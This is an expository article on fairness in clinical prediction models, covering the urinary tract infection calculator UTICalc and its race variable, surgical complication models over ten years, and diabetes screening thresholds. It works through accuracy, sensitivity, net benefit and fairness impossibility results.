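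Shaikh, Hoberman and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of a Calculator for Estimating the Probability of Urinary Tract Infection*, built version 1 of the calculator from the records of 1,686 children at one Pittsburgh hospital and kept another 384 for testing. The calculator used five yes-or-no predictors: age under 12 months, being a girl or an uncircumcised boy, a fever above 39°C, no other apparent source of fever, and whether the child was Black. Compared with the American Academy of Pediatrics algorithm, it reduced testing by 8.1% and missed infections from three to none.

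The calculator recommended a catheter sample at a risk of 2% or more. The odds at that threshold are 2 to 98, which implies that one missed infection is as bad as 49 unnecessary catheterisations.

Version 1 gave a Black child a lower risk than a nonblack child with the same signs. A later review, *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk for Urinary Tract Infection* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2022), found that nonblack children had 2.44 times the odds of infection in the 11 studies of its main analysis. If a calculator applied that ratio, it would give a Black child a risk of 1.7% when a nonblack child with the same signs had a risk of 4%, and only the nonblack child would get a catheter. The same would happen whenever the nonblack child's risk was between 2% and 4.7%.

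In 2020 the developers added an alert for children whose positive result depended on race but left the equation unchanged. The following year the Academy retired its own guideline because of improper use of race and the potential for missed diagnoses in Black and other non-White children, according to *Urinary Tract Infections in Young Children and Infants*, a review for family doctors. For version 3, in 2022, Shaikh and colleagues replaced race with two new predictors, a fever lasting at least 48 hours and an earlier urinary infection, and found similar accuracy. In the validation cohort, version 3 had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 32%.

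Clay Smith, summarising the 2022 review for the medical site JournalFeed, quoted its prediction that the change would lead to "an 18% increase in testing of Black children", without more infections found. In *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model*, Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran (2024) compared the versions on several fairness metrics and derived three further models designed to be fairer. They found that no model could improve on every metric at once, and that changes which improved racial fairness could lower overall performance.

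### Two verdicts on the same change

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that a sensitivity gap describes predictions, whereas patients care about what happens to them afterwards. They therefore compared the versions by the expected utility of the care each would lead to, on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined expected utility parity as the nonblack average minus the Black average. A value of zero means that the two groups have the same average expected utility.

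| | Version 1 | Version 3 | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference (nonblack minus Black) | 0.438 | 0.141 | below 0.0001 |
| Share of children recommended a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% | 0.649 |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | 0.536 |
| Expected utility parity (nonblack minus Black) | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | 0.437 |

The overall catheterisation rate stayed steady from version 1 to version 3, but many recommendations shifted from nonblack to Black children. Of the 112 Black children in the test set, 27 gained a catheter recommendation, 7 lost one and 78 stayed the same. Of the 180 nonblack children, 8 gained a recommendation, 35 lost one and 137 stayed the same. The net effect was a catheter recommendation for 20 more Black children, a rise of 18 percentage points, and for 27 fewer nonblack children, a fall of 15 points.

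Anderson and colleagues interpret these results as showing that equal opportunity improved but outcomes did not. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on how they calculated expected utility.

### The decision tree

A decision tree sets out a sequence of choices and chance events, with a probability on each chance branch and a utility at the end of each path. The analyst works backwards from the ends, averaging over the chance events and taking the better branch at each choice. Anderson and colleagues preferred this method to net benefit partly because net benefit adds up gains and losses and so cannot represent a patient's aversion to risk.

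Their tree has two choices and several chance events:

1. The doctor decides whether to catheterise. A child who does not get a catheter goes home without antibiotics, and UTICalc's predicted risk serves as the probability that this child has an infection.
2. If the doctor does catheterise, a urinalysis comes back positive or negative. The doctor has to choose before seeing the result, so the team forecast it from each child's clinical details. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate realistic data, and drew 1,000 simulated sets of laboratory values. They fed these into a second UTICalc equation, which uses laboratory results, and averaged its predictions.
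3. The doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.
4. The child turns out to have an infection or not. After a positive urinalysis, the probability of infection is the test's sensitivity times the child's predicted risk, divided by the probability of a positive result. This is Bayes' theorem, and a matching formula covers negative results.
5. If an infected child gets antibiotics, there is a 10% chance that the bacteria resist them.

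Every path includes a hospital cost. The team priced an emergency visit at $900 without a catheter and $1,300 with one, the catheterisation itself at $23.67, and antibiotics at about $4. A child whose infection persists comes back for a $900 visit and a course of antibiotics.

To turn a bill into a utility, they subtracted a constant k from it and squared the result. They then rescaled the squares to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted them from 1 so that higher was better. They chose k = $1,117.50 because, in their sensitivity analysis, that value made the tree indifferent between catheterising and waiting at a risk of 2%, UTICalc's own threshold. Their prices and formula give these utilities:

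| Catheter | Antibiotics | Infection | Bill | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | $900 | 0.996 |
| No | No | Yes | $1,804 | 0.642 |
| Yes | No | No | $1,324 | 1.000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | $2,228 | 0.007 |
| Yes | Yes | No | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, cured | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, resistant | $2,232 | 0.000 |

The best-scoring outcome in the table is a healthy baby who gets an unnecessary catheter, because squaring penalises any distance from $1,117.50, in either direction. A $900 bill is $217.50 below that figure and a $1,324 bill is about $206 above it, so the formula scores the cheaper visit as worse. Anderson and colleagues had meant the curve to show that each extra dollar burdens a family more than the last.

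An infected child also does better with a catheter on these figures, provided that urinalysis detects more than about 71% of infections, and the UTICalc equations that use laboratory results detect over 90%. Catheterising should therefore be the better choice at every level of risk, with no point of indifference at 2% or anywhere else. Yet under version 1 the tree left 121 of the 292 children without a catheter. Either the team's calculation used slightly different costs from those they printed, or its probabilities are inconsistent. With the printed costs and consistent probabilities, lowering k by only about $12 would put the point of indifference back at roughly 2%.

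The preprint's 56% catheterisation rate for version 3 also does not match the calculator. With a specificity of 32%, version 3 flags 68% of uninfected children and nearly all infected ones, so it must flag more than 68% of children overall.

### What the bills leave out

Without the curve, the prices alone would give a very different threshold. Catheterising an uninfected child adds about $424 to the bill, while catheterising an infected child saves roughly $320 to $350 on average, because it usually avoids a second visit. Someone who cared only about the bill would therefore catheterise when the risk of infection was above about 55%.

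The 2% threshold, by contrast, implies that finding an infection is worth 49 times the harm of a needless catheterisation. If that harm were just the extra $424, finding an infection would be worth about $20,800. In the tree, a missed infection in an uncatheterised child costs $904. The dollar costs therefore leave out most of the harm of a missed infection, so k has to account for it.

*Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) describes the missing harms. An untreated infection can spread to the bloodstream and may permanently scar the kidneys. Catheterisation is uncomfortable and can introduce an infection, and unnecessary antibiotics promote resistance. Some of these harms would make a doctor quicker to catheterise and others slower, so fitting one constant to the final threshold cannot show whether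 each harm has the right weight.

Anderson and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. In practice a doctor can prescribe antibiotics without taking a sample, but they deleted that option from the tree because it had the highest expected utility for every child under every utility function they tried. This was inevitable because they priced antibiotics at $4 and did not count the harm of resistance. Deleting the branch makes the tree's recommendations look more like ordinary practice, but it doesn't change the utilities that produced the bad advice.

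Because the tree was tuned to reproduce the 2% threshold, it cannot be used to test whether 2% is right for both groups. It also assumes that every infected child sent home has the same second visit, with the same loss of utility. If untreated infections did more harm in one group, for example because its families found it harder to return to hospital, the right threshold for that group would be lower.

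### Predicted risks in place of observed infections

Expected utility parity was −0.0151 under version 1. The measure subtracts the Black average from the nonblack one, so the negative value means that Black children had the higher expected utility. They were worse served in terms of equal opportunity, because version 1 missed a larger share of their infections.

The likely reason is that the tree scores children's care by multiplying each utility by a probability from the model under test, without using the children's actual diagnoses. Version 1 predicted lower risks for Black children, and a child with a low predicted risk has a high expected utility because it is calculated as if the child is probably healthy.

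Suppose version 1 puts a child's risk at 1% and recommends no catheter. With the utilities above, the child's expected utility is 0.992 at that risk, but 0.982 if the true risk is 4%. By underestimating the risk, the model both fails to recommend the test and overstates how well the child will do without it. The error of 0.01 is two-thirds the size of the gap between the groups.

This would not matter if the predictions were right on average within each group. Anderson and colleagues recognised that their method needs good calibration, so they measured it and repeated the analysis with recalibrated risks. Average expected utility still hardly differed between the versions. But recalibrating across all children can leave opposite errors in the two groups, as Hoessly's example of men and women showed. To test outcomes, the team could score each recommendation against the urine culture, which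 they had for every child in the test set.

The scale also makes changes look small. Most children have no infection and score close to 1 whatever the doctor does, so the average stays near 0.95. Under the printed utilities, a missed infection in an uncatheterised child lowers utility by about 0.35. The change in parity, 0.0083, is therefore equivalent to 2.3 such missed infections per 100 children, about seven of whom are infected.

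### How much 112 children can show

The gap in expected utility shrank by more than half, but Anderson and colleagues treated this as no improvement because the p-value was 0.437. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with no change, and they may be equally compatible with a large change.

The p-value is hard to explain. The preprint reports the change in expected utility parity as 0.0083 ± 0.0027, where the second number is a standard deviation from bootstrap resampling (repeatedly drawing random samples from the test data and recalculating the result). A change three standard deviations from zero would normally have a p-value of about 0.002. The equal opportunity difference fell by 0.297 ± 0.149, which is two standard deviations and would normally give a p-value of about 0.05, yet the reported value is below 0.0001. Taken at face value, the ± figures support the change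 in expected utility parity more strongly than the change in equal opportunity.

The ± figures may actually be 95% margins of error, since for the catheterisation rate they are about twice the standard deviation expected from samples of 100 children, the size the team drew. This would explain the equal opportunity p-value. But it would also put the change in parity about six standard deviations from zero, making the p-value of 0.437, on which the preprint's main conclusion depends, even harder to explain.

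The equal opportunity figures are also imprecise, because sensitivity depends only on infected children and few of the 112 Black children can have been infected. At a prevalence of 7% there would be eight. The developers used data from a case-control study, which includes extra infected children, so the true number may be higher. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity when a rule finds half of the infections, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

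| Infected children | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Effect of one more child found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 22% to 78% | 12.5 points |
| 16 | 8 | 28% to 72% | 6.3 points |
| 24 | 12 | 31% to 69% | 4.2 points |

Even with 24 infected children, the interval is 38 points wide. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within five points, a study would need about 138 infected children in the group. At 7% prevalence, that means testing almost 2,000 Black children with fever.

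Comparing two versions on the same children is more precise than this, because children who get the same recommendation from both don't affect the difference. But the change in sensitivity among Black children depends entirely on how many of the 34 whose recommendation changed had an infection.

Version 1's gap of 0.438 is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, in which the calculator missed no infections in a comparison with the Academy's algorithm. If that comparison used the same test children, version 1 would have had a sensitivity of 100% in both groups.

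### Counting the infections instead

Net benefit gives a rough check on whether the switch helped each group, and in both groups the answer depends on a single infection. The threshold implies that 49 catheterisations of uninfected children offset one detected infection. Version 3 led to 20 more catheterisations among the Black children. If these found one extra infection, the group gained the equivalent of 0.61 detected infections (1 − 19/49). If they found none, it lost 0.41. Among nonblack children, version 3 led to 27 fewer catheterisations, which amounts to a gain of 0.55 if no infection was missed as a result and a loss of 0.47 if one was.

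Black children more likely gained than lost. The equal opportunity difference fell by 0.297, and version 3 can have missed few infections in nonblack children, because its overall sensitivity in the validation cohort was 97%. Most of the narrowing must therefore have come from finding more infected Black children. If eight were infected, a rise in sensitivity of that size would mean finding about two more, a net gain of 1.6 cases after subtracting the unnecessary catheterizations. This is a guess from small numbers, but it is based on diagnoses, and it suggests the opposite of the preprint's conclusion.

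In *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race*, Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues (2023) tested version 1, which includes race, and version 3, which doesn't, on 185 children with confirmed infections and 197 without, all from the emergency department of a second hospital. At the 2% threshold, version 1 missed 12 infections, 10 of them in Black children. Version 3 missed six, two of them in Black children. With version 3, eight fewer infected Black children would have gone untested, but two more infected nonblack children would have. If 50 of the 185 infected children had been Black (a hypothetical figure), version 1's sensitivity would have been 80% for Black children and 98.5% for the others, and version 3's would have been 96% and 97%.

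Kinlin and colleagues caution that the study included only children who had both a urinalysis and a urine culture. Doctors had already chosen to test these children, and they test Black children less often. Less frequent testing may do less harm than the missed cases suggest. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children*, a study of paediatric hospitals, found that lower testing rates among Black patients were not associated with more missed diagnoses or unscheduled return visits. However, the hospitals' records would not show infections that cleared up on their own or were treated at another clinic. Shaikh also co-wrote the studies by Smith and colleagues and by Kinlin and colleagues, so neither is fully independent of the calculator's developers.

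The threshold has also changed since the period Anderson and colleagues modelled. Kinlin and colleagues report that since 2023 UTICalc has recommended testing only above 5%, and that between 2% and 5% it advises doctors to decide with the parents. They tested version 3 on 2,561 feverish children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had an infection. A 2% cut-off would have meant 1,719 urine tests and four missed infections, and a 5% cut-off 731 tests and 20 missed infections. The higher cut-off spares about 61 needless tests for each extra infection it misses. That is a good exchange if missing one infection is as bad as doing 49 needless tests, though a parent who fears kidney damage more than the catheter could reasonably prefer the lower cut-off.

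The hospitals' own doctors did better than the calculator at the 2% threshold. They tested 1,157 children and are known to have missed only two infections, although the researchers could follow up just 78% of the untested children. In this study, the largest prospective test of version 3, Kinlin and colleagues did not compare Black children with others, so they did not measure the calculator's sensitivity gap.

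## Complications after surgery: what an accuracy gap measures

The sensitivity figures for UTICalc were based on a few infected children. Accuracy counts every patient, so a hospital can measure it precisely even when the outcome is rare. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used accuracy and other measures to follow three surgical risk models for ten years. They found fairness drift, a change over time in the performance gap between groups. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. With an outcome this rare, the accuracy gap measures false alarms and almost nothing else, so it can't show whether the model was missing more pneumonia in Black patients over time.

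### Three models over ten years

The models follow the design of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which surgeons use to discuss complications with patients before an operation. Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery.

The patients were US veterans, 91% of them men and 79% White. Davis and colleagues built the models and checked their initial performance on 172,345 operations from 2013, then followed them through 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023. Race was not a predictor. The initial gaps, in percentage points, were:

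| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black minus White** | | | |
| Accuracy | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Sensitivity | +5.4 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Specificity | +2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| **Women minus men** | | | |
| Accuracy | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| Sensitivity | +8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| Specificity | +12.5 | +11.4 | +9.3 |

The racial gaps were small, and none of the three sensitivity gaps was distinguishable from zero. Over the decade, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both races, but faster for Black patients (p < 0.01 for the trend in the gap). The model had initially been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the faster decline would first have closed that gap and then reversed it. The readmission model also became less accurate overall, but its racial gap stayed stable.

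Accuracy was initially much higher for women than for men, and the gap widened in all three models. Yet the readmission and pneumonia models identified a smaller share of women's complications than of men's.

### How women can be ahead on accuracy and behind on sensitivity

Since accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, the gap between two groups splits exactly into three parts:

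Accuracy gap = (average π) × (gap in sensitivity) + (1 − average π) × (gap in specificity) + (gap in π) × (average sensitivity − average specificity)

Each average is the midpoint between the two groups. For pneumonia, the published overall figures and gaps imply roughly these values in 2013:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rate | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Share flagged | 11% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 73% |
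| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 80% |
| Net benefit at t = 3.7% | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Net benefit at t = 50% | −0.095 | −0.175 |

The 18-point shortfall in sensitivity lowers women's relative accuracy by 0.3 points, because so few patients get pneumonia. The difference in specificity adds 9.1 points and the difference in prevalence adds 0.2, for a net difference of 9.0. The rule is more accurate for women because it flags about half as many of them and so raises fewer false alarms.

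The third part of the formula is the effect of prevalence alone. A rule with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% in both groups is 93% accurate where 5% of patients have the disease and 88% accurate where 20% do. For the surgical models this effect is tiny, because each model's sensitivity is close to its specificity.

The three rules were 78% accurate for death, 68% for readmission and 81% for pneumonia. As in group B of the opening example, flagging nobody would have been more accurate, at about 99%, 91% and 98%.

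### Accuracy as net benefit at a 50% threshold

Because accuracy weights the two errors equally, it is closely tied to net benefit at t = 50%, which is TP/N − FP/N. The share of patients without the condition, 1 − π, is (FP + TN)/N. Adding the two gives (TP + TN)/N, so

Accuracy = net benefit at t = 50% + (1 − π).

The 50% here is the weight on the two errors, not the rule's threshold. The pneumonia rule flags patients at 3.7%, but accuracy weights a needless precaution as heavily as a missed case of pneumonia. With those weights, the rule does harm in both sexes, but less in women because it flags fewer of them. With the weights implied by a 3.7% threshold, it helps both sexes, with a benefit equivalent to finding about 10 cases per 1,000 operations in men and 3 in women. Some of that difference arises because men get more pneumonia. But a perfect rule would achieve the equivalent of 24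 cases per 1,000 in men and 13 in women, so the actual rule achieves about two-fifths of the possible benefit for men and only a quarter for women.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) derive equivalent relations and call accuracy an unrealistic special case of net benefit. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at both a leading machine learning conference and one devoted to algorithmic fairness. Matos and colleagues advise against accuracy gaps partly because accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally.

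### A threshold without clinical costs

The 3.7% threshold doesn't come from weighing clinical harms either. For each model, Davis and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, across all patients. The thresholds were 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. Maximising balanced accuracy is the same as maximising Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

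That choice implies a judgement about the relative harm of missed complications and false alarms. If the rule flags one more patient, whose risk is p, the expected gain in sensitivity is proportional to p/π and the expected loss of specificity to (1 − p)/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is greater than π, so the best threshold for a calibrated model is the prevalence. The readmission threshold is close to the 2013 readmission rate of 9.3%. The thresholds for death and pneumonia are higher than the rates of those outcomes (1.1% and 2.3%), which can happen when calibration is imperfect or when the maximum is hard to locate in a finite sample.

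A threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is can be very different from one chosen by the balanced-accuracy method. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Of the 894 women in their data, 49% had a malignant tumour, so the balanced-accuracy method would put the threshold near 49%. The commonly recommended threshold is 10%, and clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%.

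The death model shows what can go wrong when nobody checks a threshold against its consequences. The rule flagged 82% of the patients who died, but only 3.7% of the patients it flagged died (95% interval 3.3% to 4.1%). That is just below the 3.8% threshold, so by Hoessly's test the rule would have a net benefit of about zero if 3.8% reflected the real harms of false alarms and missed deaths. A well-calibrated model could not produce this result, since everyone it flagged would have a risk of at least 3.8%.

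Balanced accuracy is sometimes proposed as a fairer basis for comparing groups, because its formula does not include prevalence. Its implied costs do depend on prevalence, however. Setting t = π in the net benefit formula gives π × (sensitivity − false positive rate), and therefore

Balanced accuracy = ½ + (net benefit at t = π) / 2π.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, made the same point about Youden's index. At prevalence π, the index gives one missed case the same weight as (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is about 41 for men's pneumonia and 74 for women's. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist valuing a missed lung cancer differently in men and women. Groups A and B in the opening example both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but only because the measure counts a missed case as four false alarms in A and nineteen in B. Smits accepts that the index can suit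 a health system screening for a rare disease, where a positive result means only a visit to the doctor.

### What updating the models did

Davis and colleagues also kept a second version of each model up to date. Software monitored calibration across all patients and raised an alarm when it worsened. They then used a testing procedure to choose the smallest adequate correction to the predicted risks. Over the decade, this led to two updates of the death model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model.

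Updating the pneumonia model improved its performance for both Black and White patients but did not close the accuracy gap that had opened between them. Between women and men, updating brought the readmission gap back to near its initial size, partly limited the growth of the death gap, and had no detectable effect on the pneumonia gap.

Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, so the gap between them shrank. This was an unintended case of levelling down. Updating helped men more, which kept the gap from shrinking, so someone who monitored only the calibration gap would have preferred the model without updates.

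Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy, but sensitivity, which had been rising in the original model, fell below its initial level. Simple recalibration shifts or stretches the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients, so it can raise specificity only by lowering sensitivity. When 8% of patients are readmitted, a point of specificity affects accuracy 11.5 times as much as a point of sensitivity, so this exchange nearly always raises accuracy. At an 8.8% threshold, the exchange is worthwhile only if it prevents about ten false alarms for each extra missed readmission.

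The opposite happened with ADNEX. The original model underestimated the risk of cancer. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, calibration and sensitivity improved but accuracy fell, so a hospital that judged updates by accuracy might have rejected the update.

### When a widening gap is a warning

The accuracy gap still has practical advantages. It is easy to explain, and nobody has to agree on how harmful each kind of error is before calculating it. It can also be estimated more precisely than the sensitivity gap. In the pneumonia model, the 95% interval for the gap between women and men ran from 7.8 to 10.2 points for accuracy and from −34 to −1 points for sensitivity. The sensitivity interval is wide because the test set probably included only about 35 women with pneumonia. In quarterly monitoring, a change in one group's accuracy may be detectable long before a change in its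 sensitivity.

An accuracy gap can also be zero when other measures of performance have changed. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the veterans' health service calculates for more than five million people to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They examined a rule that flags the 10% of patients at highest risk. Its accuracy was 89.87% for both the 2016 and 2020 scores, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who were later hospitalised or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

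Kolla and colleagues describe this fall as performance drift, but most of it can be explained without any fault in the model. Sensitivity was about 48% in both years. The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, while the rule continued to flag one patient in ten, so a larger share of the flags were false. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes the general case, in which only prevalence changes. Sensitivity and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold then stay the same, but predictive value changes. Kolla and colleagues also found poor calibration among the patients with the highest predicted risks, which is better evidence that the model itself had deteriorated.

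A hospital that sees accuracy falling in one group should first look at sensitivity and specificity separately, to learn which type of error is increasing. Calibration within the group then shows whether the predicted risks still match how often the outcome occurs. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so it shows whether the model can still tell such patients apart. Net benefit within the group, at a threshold that clinicians have chosen, shows whether using the rule is still better than treating everyone or no one.

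Ceross and Zhu (2026) judge an update by comparing the old and new models on the same fresh patients (*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*). They warn against tracking only the absolute size of a gap, because chance makes small gaps look larger. In one of their examples, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 patients in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model appears on average to have a gap of about 2 points, so the estimated increase is only 3. Averaging over ten periods does not remove this bias. Reporting each group's rates avoids the problem and shows whether a gap narrowed because the model got worse for one group.

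The follow-up evidence for Black patients in the pneumonia model is incomplete. Specificity fell along with accuracy, so the model flagged a growing share of those who did not develop pneumonia at the 3.7% threshold. Either the model had begun to overestimate their risk, or more of them really were at higher risk, or the model had become worse at distinguishing patients who would develop pneumonia from those who would not. Overestimation specific to Black patients looks the least likely, because the calibration gap between the races showed no significant trend, apart from a rise in 2023, and the accuracy gap persisted after updating had corrected calibration in both groups. Whether the extra flags did any harm depends on how surgeons would respond to them. Breathing exercises would do a patient little harm, but postponing a necessary operation could do a great deal.

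## Diabetes screening in the United States: why error rates differ under one threshold

Even if a model estimates risk correctly in every group and a clinic applies one threshold to everybody, the rule will usually miss a larger share of sick patients in some groups than in others. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with screening for type 2 diabetes and argue that forcing the error rates to match can harm patients in every group. This is true if the threshold is right, but the harm in their diabetes data is small, and a gap in sensitivity can still be a sign that a rule works badly for one group.

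### A threshold borrowed from a guideline

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used the four rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey from 2011 to 2018, which include interviews and blood tests from a sample of Americans. They kept 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a body mass index (BMI) between 18.5 and 50. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, BMI, and race or ethnicity, because a version without race was miscalibrated within racial and ethnic groups. The rule recommends screening at a risk of 1.5% or more.

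They took that figure from *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* (Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2022). It appears to come from an existing guideline, not from weighing the harms of the two errors. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening advice, recommended diabetes screening for adults aged 35 to 70 with a BMI of 25 or more. Aggarwal and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of White adults who only just qualify, at 35 with a BMI of 25, have diabetes (95% interval 1.0% to 2.0%).

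| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes at age 35 with a BMI of 25 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Share of all patients above the 1.5% threshold | 76% | 88% | 90% | 93% |

A threshold of 1.5% implies that one missed case is as bad as about 66 needless screenings. That ratio could be reasonable for a blood test, but its only support is that the Task Force's advice implies a similar ratio for White adults. The threshold is therefore wrong for everyone if that advice is wrong for White adults.

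Chohlas-Wood and colleagues counted anyone with a positive blood test or an earlier diagnosis as having diabetes, but people who already know they have the disease gain nothing from screening. Suppose, hypothetically, that doctors had already diagnosed three-quarters of the cases in one group and two-thirds in another. A 1.5% risk of diabetes would then mean roughly a 0.4% risk of undiagnosed diabetes in the first group and 0.5% in the second. A single threshold for diabetes risk would therefore set different thresholds for undiagnosed diabetes, which is what a screening programme looks for.

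### Infra-marginality

In this invented example, a clinic acts when a patient's risk is 10% or higher, and every patient has a risk of either 30% or 5%. Groups C and D have 1,000 patients each, but different proportions of patients at each risk.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 30% risk, all flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 5% risk, none flagged | 500 | 900 |
| Cases found | 150 | 30 |
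| Cases missed | 25 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 8% |

Sensitivity differs by 46 points between the groups, even though the risks are exactly right and the clinic treats patients with the same risk identically, whichever group they belong to. When risks are calibrated, the expected number of cases in any set of patients is the sum of their risks, so sensitivity is the share of a group's total risk that comes from patients above the threshold. In group D, most of the total risk comes from 900 people whose individual risks are too low to justify screening.

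Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality, a term they credit to Ian Ayres. Marginal patients are those whose risk is close to the threshold. A small change in the threshold affects only them, and they are the patients to compare when checking whether the clinic holds two groups to the same standard. Error rates also depend on patients whose risk is further from the threshold.

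Sensitivity can differ between groups even when prevalence is the same. If 1,000 patients all had a 12% risk, the rule would flag all of them and find every case. If half of another 1,000 had a 19% risk and half had a 5% risk, prevalence would again be 12%, but the rule would flag only the higher-risk half and find 79% of cases.

In the diabetes data, the 1.5% rule misses 1.7% of White people with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian people with it. Sensitivity is therefore about 1.6 points lower for White people, which makes them the worse-served group by this measure. The Asian figure may be too low. If the 7% of Asian patients below the threshold had an average risk of just 0.5%, and 15% of Asian people had diabetes, the rule would miss about 0.2% of Asian cases, which is still lower than the White figure.

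Whether this gap counts as large depends on how an auditor expresses it. According to *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, under the guidance in some fairness toolkits, a ratio between groups must be between 80% and 125% for a model to be fair. The ratio of White to Asian sensitivity is about 98%, which passes. For the same patients, the ratio of the shares missed is more than 17 to 1, which fails.

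### What cannot be equal at the same time

An auditor might hope to find a rule with equal error rates in which a flag also means the same thing for every group. When prevalence differs, no imperfect rule can do both. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for scores that predict reoffending. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are sick. By definition, a rule has (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of true positives is N × π × sensitivity, and the number of healthy patients is N × (1 − π), so

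False positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. In the opening example, group A has a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity of 80%, a PPV of 40% and a false positive rate of 30%. Group B has a prevalence of 5%. With A's sensitivity and PPV, B would have a false positive rate of 6.3%. With A's sensitivity and false positive rate, B would have a PPV of 12.3%, so a flagged patient in B would be less than a third as likely to be sick as one in A.

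Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the risks themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for sick people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both. Call those two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its prevalence, so

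πx + (1 − π)y = π, and therefore y/(1 − x) = π/(1 − π).

The left side is the same in both groups, but the right side differs unless prevalence is equal. The only other exception is a perfect model, with x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because satisfying them even approximately requires data close to one of these special cases.

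The conflict also appears in simulation. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models on synthetic patients, found that the better of its recalibration methods did not reliably narrow gaps in error rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) try to avoid the theorem by weakening calibration to a condition called spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. But a doctor who acts at a threshold still needs full calibration near it.

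### The cost of moving a threshold

In the opening example, lowering group B's threshold until its sensitivity matched group A's would reduce B's net benefit. Suppose this flags 150 more patients, 10 of whom are ill.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 40 |
| False positives | 95 | 235 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 24.7% |
| PPV | 24% | 14.5% |
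| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.0194 | 0.0139 |

The added patients have an average risk of 6.7%, below the 10% at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the harms. Yet the sensitivity gap falls from 20 points to zero, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 20 points to about 5. Someone who looked only at the gaps would conclude that group B had benefited from the change.

Acting on a patient whose risk is p changes net benefit by (p − t)/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, so the loss is small just below the threshold and larger further down. For the 150 patients in group B, the total loss is equivalent to 5.6 cases.

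Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make a similar calculation for screening rates. Their rule screens about 85% of all patients. To screen 85% of each group, a clinic would have to lower the risk threshold from 1.5% to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Nine more in every 100 White patients would then be screened despite a risk below 1.5%, and eight in every 100 Asian patients would no longer be screened despite a risk above 1.5%. On average, the affected patients in both groups would be worse off.

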